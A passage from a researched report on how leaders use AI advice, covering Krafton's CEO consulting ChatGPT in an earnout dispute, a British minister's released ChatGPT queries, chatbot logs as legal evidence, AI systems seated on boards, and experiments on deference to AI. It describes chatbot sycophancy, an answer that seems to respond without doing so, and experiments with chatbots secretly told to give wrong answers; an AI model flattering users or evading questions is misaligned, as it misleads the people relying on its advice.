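The dispute continued for a few months. Bloomberg Law's *Subnautica Developers Say Krafton Press Leak Defied Court Ruling* (2026) reported that the developers accused Krafton in a 20 March filing of leaking a release date to undermine Gill. *Subnautica 2* went on sale in an unfinished "early access" version on 15 May and sold four million copies in five days, according to 문영수's *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의* (2026). Krafton's forecast a year earlier had tied the earnout to sales of about 1.67 million.

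On 1 July 2026, a year after the firings, Krafton disclosed that the sellers had withdrawn the suit after a settlement, so the court never ruled on the money. Krafton did not disclose the terms. Gill, who resigned as part of the settlement, told Bloomberg that all the studio's employees would receive bonuses in three annual instalments and that staff would get "significantly more" than under the original terms, according to PC Gamer's *Reinstated Subnautica 2 studio CEO immediately peaces out*. The total may be above or below the $191.8 million that Krafton had feared, but the plan did not eliminate the obligation.

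### Krafton's own account

Krafton at first denied that Kim had used ChatGPT to look for a way out of the earnout, and called the allegation a distraction. In court transcripts released the next day, Kim described using it, according to PC Gamer's *After Krafton denied its CEO consulted with ChatGPT on the Subnautica 2*. He testified that when he learned how little the founders were doing on the game, he talked to the legal, finance, corporate and public relations teams, and "also actually searched on ChatGPT to get faster answers" about Krafton's rights, "just like Google search".

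Gioino writes that Kim bypassed his legal team, but Will records that Kim had involved the Legal Department before he turned to ChatGPT on 2 June. Kim also acknowledged making dozens of ChatGPT queries a day on Krafton's general business, so this use was part of a habit.

The comparison with Google is weaker because a search for "earnout cancellation" returns pages that other people wrote for other purposes. Kim received a strategy for his own dispute, with an "implementation roadmap by scenario", and gave it to the executive running the plan.

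Kim said he deleted the chats because he had learned that OpenAI could use confidential company information for "learning purposes". But lawyers for the former studio heads pointed out that other chats from around the same time survived. The deleted chats included the conversation of 2 June and the one about the no-deal scenario.

In a statement quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Krafton CEO confirms he "actually searched on ChatGPT" for "faster answers"*, Krafton said the former leaders had shown "little interest" in *Subnautica 2* and had forced the company to make a change. Will accepted that the founders had given up game development, and Cleveland was spending at most four hours a week on the studio. Kim may also have felt obliged to resist the payment, since he wrote to Park that being a "pushover" would be a breach of duty for a registered director. None of these reasons came from a chatbot.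 They help explain why Krafton wanted to avoid paying, but they did not give it a right under the contract to fire anyone.

### What would probably have happened without ChatGPT

Kim wanted to avoid the earnout before he asked ChatGPT, and he still wanted to avoid it after the first answer advised against it. Under the influence formula, this would count as one piece of contrary advice and no change of position. Many executives in SAP's survey expected that they would change their position in such a case.

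There is also little evidence that ChatGPT hardened Kim's position. On 1 June, the day before the exchange with Park, he was already complaining of a bad deal and of being made a fool of. His remark about being dragged around followed both ChatGPT's discouraging answer and Park's warning, and either could have provoked it.

The argument that ChatGPT had influence depends on the third effect, supplying the means. Will attributes the task force to ChatGPT's suggestion, and the lock on Steam closely matched its advice. The studio could not launch without Steam, and the lockout led Gill to negotiate.

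Even here, Krafton's actions matching the advice doesn't prove that the advice caused them. Yoon was circulating a draft of an announcement to fans on 4 June, after talking to Kim. Will doesn't give an exact date for the no-deal strategy, so the staff may have thought of addressing the fans before ChatGPT recommended it. Legal departments write stern letters without a chatbot's advice, and a publisher that wants to stop a game's release will eventually think of the shop that sells it. Krafton had lawyers, publicists and a head of strategy, who could probably have assembled most of this plan themselves, perhaps in weeks rather than days.

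The firings are even harder to trace to ChatGPT. The summary that Will quotes contains advice to prepare for resignations and departures but no advice to dismiss anyone, although a caption on Gioino's article states that ChatGPT told the company to oust Gill. Kim had been considering dismissals before the 2 June chat. On 9 June Yoon outlined a way to replace the other directors and keep Gill, and it was Yoon who proposed going ahead with a takeover on 27 June.

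Krafton would therefore probably have fought the earnout without ChatGPT, and might well have fired the three. It is less certain that the company would have moved as fast or gone as far. Park had urged caution more than once, and if Kim had next met with lawyers instead of receiving a finished strategy, he might have settled for a long negotiation. A human strategist could also have refused to write the plan, or put the objections on its first page. ChatGPT seems to have contributed to how Krafton carried out the decision, but it is doubtful that it caused the decision.

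Others at Krafton knew about Kim's consultations. Yoon agreed at trial that Kim had sent him messages of "GPT making recommendations". According to a lawyer who cross-examined Krafton's witnesses, executives said that Kim should return to Korea and "start working with humans". Such objections are part of the accountability that Bryson wanted around a leader, but they had little effect. The sellers were the ones who could force a reversal, because they had a contract they could enforce in court.

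### Seven questions from a British minister

Kyle's conversations became public because he had mentioned using ChatGPT in his job and the magazine *New Scientist* asked to see them. Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2025), published on 11 March 2025, contains seven questions with ChatGPT's answers:

- which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience suited to his ministerial responsibilities
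- which of those had the most listeners
- why small and medium-sized businesses in Britain were so slow to adopt AI
- what digital inclusion means
- what the definition of digital inclusion is
- how to explain antimatter to someone without a scientific background
- how to explain quantum succinctly

In four of the seven questions, the minister asked for a definition or a plain explanation. A new science minister needs to learn such things, and a wrong answer about antimatter would at worst cause brief embarrassment at a laboratory visit. In the podcast question, the minister asked for a recommendation, which is close to delegating the decision, but only an afternoon of the minister's time was at stake. Heavy reliance on a chatbot therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the decision is important.

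Kyle's follow-up about listeners also shows how a chatbot can seem to answer a question without doing so. He asked which programme had the larger audience. ChatGPT replied that listener figures were not public, called two programmes "particularly prominent", gave a total of 140 million downloads for one of them, and concluded that either would do, without saying which was larger.

Only the question about small businesses bears on policy. It assumes that adoption is slow, and ChatGPT's answer began by agreeing, without giving a figure. The answer listed ten reasons, including cost, lack of skills and lack of government support. Although Kyle had asked only for causes, it also listed "possible solutions", including government grants and subsidies, training programmes and awareness campaigns. It cited no sources. If Kyle later commissioned work on the problem, both the diagnosis and the remedies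 could have come from the chatbot. But the ideas are so familiar that his officials would have produced much the same list, and nothing in the release connects the answer to a policy.

The release covers only what Kyle asked in his official capacity, and the questions are undated. It is duller than the Krafton record, partly because of how each became public. A lawsuit exposes what people accused of wrongdoing typed when they had the most to hide, while a request for a minister's official queries produces only what the minister was willing to put on an official record. Ordinary consultations on serious matters, such as a chief executive asking whether to enter a market, seldom become public either way.

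Reporters in Washington State obtained a much larger set in 2025, thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from city officials in Everett and Bellingham. The officials had used ChatGPT for tasks including emails, social media posts and policy documents. Most of this is the kind of text that staff draft for a mayor.

### When a chat becomes a public record

The release of Kyle's ChatGPT records depended on the wording of the request. The magazine first asked for his whole ChatGPT history, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology refused in February 2025. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *FOI act could cover use of AI tools* (2025), the department refused because the history would mix personal and official conversations. The magazine then asked only for what Kyle had typed as secretary of state, and received it a month later.

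Journalists had previously tried and failed to obtain ministers' search histories. The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?* explains that these stayed private because a search does not produce new information. A chatbot's answer is new text, which the department then holds. A minister's question about why small firms avoid AI may therefore stay private if typed into Google but not if put to ChatGPT. This distinction is getting harder to apply now that search engines write answers too.

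New Scientist later described the release as a precedent for how British law treats chatbots. Lawyers at Mason Hayes & Curran think Irish law could also cover officials' chatbot use. The Scottish Government (2025) said in April, in response to a question, that it had issued no guidance on ChatGPT to officials or ministers since the Kyle story.

### Chats as evidence in court

Companies are not subject to freedom of information laws, but in an American lawsuit each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including chatbot conversations. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You* lists the Krafton case among a growing number in which one party used another's chatbot records as evidence. Deleting a chat may not keep its contents out of a lawsuit. Krafton told the court it could not find Kim's search histories, but his message to Park and the strategy he sent to Yoon survived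 in other people's files.

If Kim had asked Krafton's lawyers the same questions, they might have been protected by privilege, the rule that keeps certain communications with a lawyer out of evidence. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that executives' direct use of AI tools may not be privileged when it doesn't involve legal advice from counsel. Some coverage went further, such as The Asia Business Daily's *Conversations with AI Detailed in Court Ruling... Not Protected by ACP* (attorney-client privilege). But Will's analysis doesn't discuss whether Kim's chats were privileged.

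Bradley Heppner, a financial executive facing fraud charges, used Claude on his own initiative to work through his possible defence, then shared the results with his lawyers. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan ruled that privilege did not protect the documents, because Claude is not a lawyer and because Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality. The privacy policy of Claude's maker allowed the company to keep what users typed and disclose it to others, including the authorities. Giving the documents to a lawyer afterwards did not make them privileged.

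Rakoff also ruled that Heppner's chats with Claude were not protected as work product, a separate category for material that lawyers and their clients prepare for a case, because his lawyers had not told him to use Claude. If they had, the result might have been different, since Claude might then have counted as the lawyers' assistant. One trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and a company whose contract keeps its chats confidential would have a better argument than Heppner did.

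Kim's explanation for deleting his chats and Rakoff's reason for admitting Heppner's documents both rest on the fact that the company running the chatbot may see and use what people type. Executives now have good reason to route sensitive questions through a lawyer. That may improve the advice, since a lawyer will read the answer first. It will also leave outsiders with fewer conversations to study, and those that are disclosed will come mostly from careless people.

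### Whether directors may rely on a chatbot

Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law gives company directors a defence when they follow bad advice in good faith. They are "fully protected" when they rely on the company's records, or on information from its officers, employees or board committees. They may also rely on any other person if they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's "professional or expert competence" and if the person was chosen "with reasonable care" on the company's behalf.

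A director who asks ChatGPT about a merger would struggle to fit this description. The statute refers to a person, and a chatbot is not one in any ordinary legal sense. A director could argue that the company behind the chatbot is a legal person, but that company has not presented an opinion to the board or agreed to advise it, and its terms of use usually disclaim responsibility for the answers. A director could more easily show reasonable care in selecting a tool that their own company had tested than in selecting an app on their own phone.

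The Krafton ruling concerned a broken contract, not a director's duty of care, so it gives no guidance on whether consulting a chatbot breaches that duty. The statute doesn't forbid consulting one. A director who reads an answer, checks it and then decides has the usual protection courts give informed business judgments, and the consultation might even help show that the director was well informed.

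The statute's wording seems to favour advice that comes through staff. If a finance chief asks ChatGPT to assess a takeover target and puts the answer in a board paper under their own name, the directors are relying on an officer's report, which the statute covers. It probably doesn't cover a director who gets the same answer directly from ChatGPT. The directors' protection would weaken if they knew the finance chief pasted in such answers without reading them, because they could hardly claim to be relying on the report in good faith.

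## AI systems given a formal place on boards and in cabinets

Directors who consult ChatGPT usually do so alone, but some companies and governments have announced formal roles for AI systems. International Holding Company (IHC), a conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, announced in February 2024 that an AI system named Aiden Insight would attend its board meetings. In 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI system a vote on its board, and the United Arab Emirates and Albania announced places for AI systems in government.

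The idea of giving AI a formal place on a board predates chatbots. Fortune (2024) reports that a Hong Kong firm, Deep Knowledge Ventures, used an algorithm named VITAL, which a managing partner said helped the board make more "logical decisions".

| System | Where | Announced role | Vote | Who answers for decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aiden Insight | Board of IHC | Observer, from 2024 | No | The five human directors |
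| SKAI | Board of Samruk-Kazyna | Member, from September 2025 | Yes | Unclear for SKAI's own vote |
| National Artificial Intelligence System | UAE Cabinet and federal boards | Advisory member, from January 2026 | None announced | Presumably the ministers and directors |
| Diella | Albanian government | "Minister" for public procurement, from September 2025 | None known | The prime minister, by decree |

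### An observer in Abu Dhabi

IHC (2024) announced that Aiden would process decades of business and financial data along with market trends and economic indicators. Its tasks would include assessing risks, supporting strategy and monitoring compliance. Microsoft was building it with G42, a technology company that, like IHC, is chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan. IHC later named a different UAE company, Aleria, as the developer.

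Aiden's first meeting was on 6 May 2024. IHC (2024) reported the next day that the system had produced a breakdown of the company's performance, recommendations for raising revenue and a plan for cutting costs.

At that meeting the directors also approved a plan to buy back up to 5 billion dirhams (about $1.4 billion) of IHC's shares, according to IHC's *Corporate Governance Report*. Reddy (2024), in *Aiden Insight plays a stellar role in decision making at IHC*, asked IHC whether Aiden had suggested the buyback. IHC replied that the board had initiated it and that Aiden had "supported the decision, recognising the board's rationale". Aiden's support may have made the directors more confident, but there is no sign that it changed their decision.

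IHC gave Reddy one example of what the system had found, a pattern in financial data that led to "a significant cost-saving opportunity". It didn't give the amount saved or name the business involved. In a release the following February, IHC's chief executive, Syed Basar Shueb, said that senior executives had "adopted and implemented" Aiden's recommendations (IHC, 2025). If so, the system has influenced how they run IHC, but outsiders can't judge how much because IHC hasn't named a decision it affected.

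The recommendations that have become public are general. Aletihad's *International Holding Company unveils next-gen AI observer* (2025) lists those that version 2.0 produced after the first-quarter results, including better tax planning, discipline in allocating capital, vigilance about risk and a stronger focus on AI. Another was to use products from Aleria, Aiden's developer, to spread Aiden's insights through IHC's governance, a conflict of interest that a board would probably notice in a human consultant.

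Aiden's dashboard may matter more than Aiden's recommendations. It combines data from all of IHC's 1,000-plus subsidiaries. The five directors met four times in 2024 and could not have read a thousand sets of accounts, so the choice of figures for the dashboard helps determine what they discuss. A dashboard with no name or formal place on the board would have the same influence.

IHC told Reddy that all decisions remain with the board. Its governance report for 2024 treats Aiden's appointment as a significant event, but the list of board members and the attendance table include only the five people. The web page introducing IHC's *2025 Annual Report* doesn't mention Aiden, but a summary could easily leave that out, so it is unclear whether Aiden still attends meetings in late 2026.

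### A voting member in Kazakhstan

*First in the Region* (2025), by Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund Samruk-Kazyna, presents SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) as a "digital independent member of the Board of Directors" with voting rights. SKAI uses a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and analyses regulations, other fund documents and the board's decisions since 2008. It runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. Marabai (2025) writes in *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that SKAI's vote covers strategic, financial and governance matters.

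"Independent" is an odd description of SKAI. Independent directors are supposed to have no ties to the company that could bias their judgment, but SKAI learned from the fund's files and depends on a fund company's hardware. The fund doesn't seem to count SKAI as independent. *Board of Directors*, a chapter of Samruk-Kazyna's 2025 sustainability report, lists eight board members and four independent directors, all of them people. A system trained on past decisions may also be better at detecting when a proposal breaks with precedent than when the precedent was a mistake.

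Kazakhstan's prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, chairs the board. *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025) describes SKAI's first meeting, where the system supplied figures on the fund's purchases from Kazakh producers. Those purchases had risen by 75%, from 411 billion tenge in the first nine months of 2024 to 721 billion in the same months of 2025. SKAI also forecast that purchases would far exceed the year's plan. Bektenov stressed the importance of supporting domestic producers, which the fund already had instructions to do, and the meeting ended with an order to do more. SKAI's figures suited a policy the government already had. The official account mentions no vote.

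Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of its 2025 annual report, records that SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held after its election on 26 September. The report attributes members' absences to "objective reasons" and doesn't explain why SKAI missed a meeting. The board met in person five times in 2025 and held its other 16 meetings by absentee voting. At least one of SKAI's six meetings must therefore have been an absentee one, where taking part presumably means returning a vote. The figures don't show how SKAI voted or whether it ever disagreed with the human members.

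SKAI's vote would seldom be decisive. If all seven human members vote and a simple majority is needed, an eighth vote can turn a four–three win into a tie but can't make the losing side win. It can settle the matter only if a human member is absent or abstains and the others split evenly. A state-owned fund chaired by the prime minister may not have many votes that close. SKAI is probably more likely to influence a decision through the analysis that directors read before they vote.

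Assigning responsibility for SKAI's vote is harder. A human director who votes recklessly may face a lawsuit, or at least embarrassment, but SKAI can only lose its seat. In its announcement, the fund named nobody who would answer for a bad vote. The government that elected the system and the engineers who maintain it could blame each other.

SKAI is still on Samruk-Kazyna's board. The fund's *Board of Directors* web page lists it beside Nurlan Baibazarov, who joined in April 2026. The Kazakhstan Stock Exchange's notice of his election, *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), says the board has "eight people", which is correct only if SKAI is one of them. But it is now less clear what exactly holds the seat, because the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, uses the name SKAI for a whole collection of AI and data tools across the group in the Prime Minister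 of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes*.

### Advisers and ministers in government

On 20 June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister, announced that the National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet in January 2026, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025). Middle East AI News reported that it would also advise the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. It was to support decisions, produce immediate analyses and make policy more efficient. According to the same report, the Cabinet had already tried the system successfully.

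The government now describes the system as in operation. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* calls it, in a single sentence, an advisory member of federal, ministerial and government company boards. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* reports that federal boards have had it since January 2026. These accounts are some evidence that the rollout happened, but they don't show what data the system receives, what advice it has given the Cabinet or whether any minister changed course as a result.

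In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed renamed the Ministerial Development Council the AI and Development Council. It reviews policies and legislation before they reach the Cabinet and supervises the spread of AI through the federal government, according to the Government of Dubai Media Office. If the AI system advises this council as planned, it could be advising on the expansion of the government's own use of AI, and ministers might reasonably want a human opinion on that subject.

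In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement. Diella had previously been a virtual assistant on the state's online services portal. The decree on the new government made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so legal responsibility stayed with a person. Diella's announced job was to help award public contracts without corruption. If it did choose the winners, the government would be delegating decisions on tenders to it, but not the questions a cabinet debates.

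### Boards made entirely of AI agents

*Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* reports an experiment in which researchers at the business schools INSEAD and Wharton compared human boards with all-AI boards deliberating the same business case. The AI board was a multi-agent simulation, in which several AI agents, usually with different assigned roles, respond to one another. It did well enough that a columnist in the Institute of Directors' magazine suggested, in *Aye, robot*, adding human directors to the list of endangered species, but conceded that this was an exaggeration.

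The result is plausible because a language model can read a long board pack in moments, while a part-time director with several other jobs may only skim it. But a written case leaves out much of a board's work, because somebody has already identified the problem and collected the relevant facts. In a discussion of similar experiments on executive tasks, the BCG Henderson Institute points out that real executives face "unframed and shifting challenges, often with insufficient or inaccurate data".

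Nobody has to carry out a simulated board's decisions, so judges can score how well the board argued but not whether its plan would have worked. The agents also don't have to dismiss a chief executive they have known for ten years or persuade a bank to keep lending. If the agents all run on the same model, they may share its blind spots, and a unanimous vote would then be worth little more than one agent's opinion.

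The article also cites a poll of 500 chief executives, 94% of whom believed that AI could give better advice than at least one of their board members. This standard is easy to meet, since AI only has to give better advice than the weakest member of the board.

### What a named system lets others check

The prime minister's office published the procurement figures that SKAI supplied, and they seem to contain a mistake. They show 7,227 contracts with 497 producers for the first nine months of 2025, but only 414 contracts with 516 producers for the same months of 2024. That would mean there were fewer contracts than producers in 2024, and that the average contract's value fell by about nine-tenths a year later. Somebody probably dropped a digit. The error could have come from SKAI, the fund's records or the person who prepared the web page, but readers can spot it and ask about it because the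 figures are public. If ChatGPT gives Senator Tuberville a wrong figure on a drive across Alabama, nobody else is likely to find out.

A board can also question a named system together and record the answers in its minutes. IHC told Reddy that when a director disagrees with one of Aiden's recommendations, the system presents the data and reasoning behind it. Several directors can use Aiden at once, which IHC praised for "aligning different perspectives". A shared adviser can also leave a board with fewer independent views.

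The public sees much less than the people at board meetings. IHC publishes the board's resolutions but not Aiden's advice on each one, so shareholders can't compare the two. A director could also consult AskIHC, the quick-query tool in version 2.0 of Aiden, before a meeting without telling the others. The company might have a log of the query, but the other directors would have to know to ask for it.

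Directors can still use other chatbots at home when their board has formally appointed an AI system. INSEAD Knowledge reports that some directors had used AI for personal tasks but very few had made it part of their board work. A small group used language models to prepare for meetings or to test assumptions during discussions. Testing assumptions during discussions is closer to what Aiden offers.

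### The charge of publicity

Fergana News asked whether SKAI would help Samruk-Kazyna or was "simply a publicity stunt". There is good reason for suspicion, because SKAI and Aiden were both introduced in ways that do nothing to improve their analysis. The fund unveiled SKAI to Kazakhstan's president at a large technology forum, while the country was trying to become a fully digital economy within three years. In Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Tahnoon chaired the board that appointed Aiden, and he also chaired both the company that was building it and the emirate's council on AI policy. IHC gave the software a first name and surname, and quotes it in press releases as though it were an executive.

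Most of the support for the appointments comes from people who run the organisations involved. When the fund unveiled SKAI, Zhakupov called it a "quantum leap" in which "technology and people are starting to make decisions together". Shueb pointed to the recommendations that IHC's executives had implemented. Their praise is weak evidence because both men were promoting systems their own organisations use. SKAI's attendance record and continued place on the board are better evidence that the appointment outlasted the launch, although the board could be ignoring SKAI.

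An appointment can be both good publicity and useful to the board. The publicity also tells shareholders and journalists that there is a system to ask about, which private consultation does not. Samruk-Kazyna could answer much of the criticism by publishing SKAI's recommendation and vote on each matter beside the board's decision, with commercial secrets removed, though the critics would have a stronger case if SKAI and the board never differed.

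## Experiments on whether AI advice changes decision-makers' judgments

Experiments can measure the influence of AI advice in a way that public records can't, but most use artificial tasks and ordinary participants. A few have tested executives, business owners and future army officers.

### Measuring how far a person moves

For numerical judgments, researchers often use the weight of advice, the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person moves after seeing it:

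weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a finance minister expects a new tax to raise £100 million. A chatbot estimates £140 million, and the minister settles on £120 million. The weight of advice is (120 − 100) ÷ (140 − 100) = 0.5. A minister who ignored the chatbot would score 0, and one who adopted its figure would score 1.

This measure captures partial changes that a count of reversed decisions misses. It is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate and erratic when the two are close. It also doesn't measure confidence, so it can't show when a minister stops doubting their own figure after hearing it repeated.

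People usually move only part of the way towards advice. In a summary of this research, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, note that the distance depends on what people already know, how uncertain they are, how expert the adviser seems and what is at stake. In their own model, a person averages the first estimate and the advice according to how precise each seems, which gives:

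weight of advice = r ÷ (1 + r)

Here r is the perceived precision of the advice relative to the person's own estimate. If the two seem equally precise, r is 1 and the advice gets a weight of 0.5. If the advice seems three times as precise, it gets a weight of 0.75. Because r depends on perception, people can give a chatbot's advice more weight when it sounds more expert, even if it is no more accurate.

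Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an online game in which 69 people made forecasts about municipal tasks, received numerical advice and then forecast again. When two AI sources gave advice, participants gave their own first forecast roughly one-third of the weight, as the model predicts for someone who trusts themselves and both sources equally. A leader who consults both ChatGPT and Gemini may therefore give their own view less weight than a leader who consults only one.

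### Executives forecasting Nvidia's share price

In *Research*, a *Harvard Business Review* article, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed managers and executives a recent chart of the share price of Nvidia, the chipmaker, and asked each to privately forecast the price one month ahead. They then randomly assigned participants either to consult ChatGPT without talking to colleagues or to discuss the question in small groups without AI. Everyone then made a second forecast.

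*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the ChatGPT group raised its forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while the discussion group lowered its forecasts by about $2.20. The two groups started with similar expectations and ended about $7.31 further apart. By the end of the month, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts had proved less accurate than its first, while the discussion group's had proved more accurate.

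The researchers measured overconfidence by checking whether people gave forecasts with decimals, such as $131.40 instead of $130. Consulting ChatGPT made people more likely to do this, and talking to peers made them less likely. This measure is indirect because someone might copy decimals from a chatbot's answer without feeling more confident.

Çelebi puts the number of participants at "over 300", but the magazine's own summary and the article's database abstract both give "nearly 300", so the lower figure is better.

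The experiment is good evidence that a short consultation can change executives' forecasts. The evidence on accuracy is weaker because everyone forecast the price of one stock, Nvidia, over one month. If the price had jumped, the more optimistic group would have looked more accurate. The executives weren't investing money based on their forecasts, and their version of ChatGPT had no live market data. Current chatbots can search the news and forecast much better.

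There is some reason to think the optimism wasn't due to chance. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found that language models' forecasts extended recent price trends too far, although individual shares' returns tend to reverse. The forecasts were also too optimistic, and their confidence ranges were too narrow. Nvidia's price had risen steeply, so a model with these biases would probably have raised forecasts.

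Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest several other causes. Executives may have deferred to ChatGPT because its answers were detailed and confident. ChatGPT also lacks the unease a person may feel when looking at a steeply rising chart. In the discussions, executives may have held back their boldest forecasts to avoid looking naive. The experiment didn't test these explanations separately.

### Following answers that are wrong

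In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested for cognitive surrender, their term for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. In three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, they used puzzles with known answers and secretly controlled whether the chatbot was right. In the Nvidia experiment, nobody knew the right answer when ChatGPT gave its advice.

The puzzles came from a test in which a wrong answer comes to mind easily. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with a GPT-4o chatbot could ignore it or ask it anything. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

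The first experiment had 359 participants, of whom 121 had no chatbot.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which people opened the chat | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed the chatbot after opening the chat | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Answered correctly, whether or not they opened it | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

When the chatbot gave a deliberately wrong answer, people who opened the chat therefore followed it about four times in five. Some of them would probably have given the same answer without the chatbot, because the wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and participants without a chatbot got more than half the questions wrong.

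The last row of the table allows a better estimate of the chatbot's influence. Access to a faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. If it affected only the roughly 53% of cases in which people opened the chat, it turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 27% of those cases. By the same calculation, a correct chatbot raised accuracy by about 46 percentage points in the cases where people consulted it. Both effects are large, but the harmful one is much smaller than the 79.8% figure suggests.

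Average confidence was 77.0% among people with access to the chatbot and 65.3% among those without, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall significantly when people happened to receive more wrong answers. For a leader, the added confidence could be the more lasting effect, because someone who feels sure has less reason to ask anyone else.

Shaw and Nave then gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. Without the chatbot, hurried people got 32.6% right, compared with 46.9% for those with unlimited time. Time pressure didn't clearly make people more likely to follow wrong advice, but hurried people who rejected it were less likely to find the correct answer themselves. When the chatbot was correct, hurried people who used it regularly got 71.3% right.

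Participants followed wrong AI advice less often when they received both money and feedback. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, but still followed it in more than half of cases. They were also slightly more likely to accept correct advice. Because these participants received both incentives and feedback, the experiment can't show which one helped.

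A prime minister has far more at stake than participants who stand to gain or lose 20 cents, but rarely gets feedback as quickly. A tariff's effects may take years to appear, and economists may still disagree about them. Senior people may therefore have reason to check a chatbot's advice but be unable to learn when it is wrong.

Wharton Executive Education (2026) said the research had significant implications for anyone managing people, but the participants came from a university laboratory and an online recruitment service, and they solved puzzles. Half of the chatbot's answers were also deliberately wrong, a much higher error rate than a current model would produce on such questions.

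### Advice to people who already lean one way

A leader seeking a second opinion already has a view, and a sycophantic chatbot might strengthen it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* with 1,500 people and 30 decision tasks, including investing, forecasting the stock market, supporting public policies and sharing money. Participants said which way they were leaning and then made their decision after a chat with an AI, a chat with a deliberately more sycophantic AI, or no chat.

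The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who began with opposite leanings ended up closer together than similar people who had no chat. The gap narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations, a modest effect. The narrowing was at least marginally significant in ten tasks, and the gap widened in one.

Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had expected the opposite result, that AI advice would push people further apart. The most likely explanation for the actual result is that users learned something even from slanted answers. A chatbot's answer may mostly support a minister's plan but still include a drawback the minister had forgotten. Choices converged more when the AI's answers contained a larger share of opposing arguments and more facts.

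Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the convergence, but did not leave people significantly further apart than those who had no chat. Participants became more confident that they had chosen well. They also became more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, so some of that confidence was justified.

These findings support the idea that AI quietly influences leaders' decisions rather than merely confirming what they already think, because advice that brings opposing views closer together must change at least one of them. But participants had only just formed their leanings and had told nobody else. A president who has defended a policy in public for months would probably be harder to persuade.

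A newer chatbot had no detectable effect in a different task. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and promised to carry out the winner's choice. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample of 572 included the participants who served as advisers.

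People rated ChatGPT's advice as considerably more convincing and of higher quality than human advice, and found ChatGPT more trustworthy. But the differences in average donations were not statistically significant. People gave £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person, and £30.40 with no advice. The evidence that ChatGPT made no difference compared with no advice was weak, so it could still have a modest effect.

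Part of the reason may be that ChatGPT adapted to the person asking. When the researchers asked the model directly to make the donation decision, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversations where it suggested a donation, the average suggestion was £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. Someone who tested only the model's own decisions would have wrongly predicted that it would urge people to give everything away.

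The study also suggests that surveys of executives' trust in AI may not show how much its advice changes their decisions, because people can greatly prefer an adviser and still make much the same decision.

### Screening other people's proposals

Leaders often have to decide which proposals deserve a closer look. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025) describes a field experiment on this task with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for solutions to social problems. The participants, 72 experts and 156 non-experts, screened 48 entries to a global health competition. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendations without reasons, and some saw the recommendations with a written rationale.

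Lane and Boussioux (2025) found that, across 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with its recommendation. The conference abstract, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), gives the figure as "19%", which could mean a smaller, relative increase. If people without AI would have agreed with it 60% of the time, a 19-point rise would take agreement to 79%, while a 19% rise would take it to about 71%.

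Written rationales made screeners rely more on the AI rather than helping them spot bad recommendations. Much of their agreement with the AI was driven by persuasive wording and consistency across the judging criteria. The screeners had many entries to review and may have treated a fluent rationale as a check that someone had already done.

The effect was strongest when the AI recommended rejection. An entry that passes screening will face further scrutiny, so someone may still notice its faults, but a rejected entry usually gets no further review that could show the AI was wrong. Senator Schatz's use of AI to analyse funding requests carries a similar risk.

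The AI may have been right, so agreeing with it isn't necessarily a mistake. The 19-point figure measures deference, not harm, and doesn't separate experts from non-experts.

### Kenyan business owners

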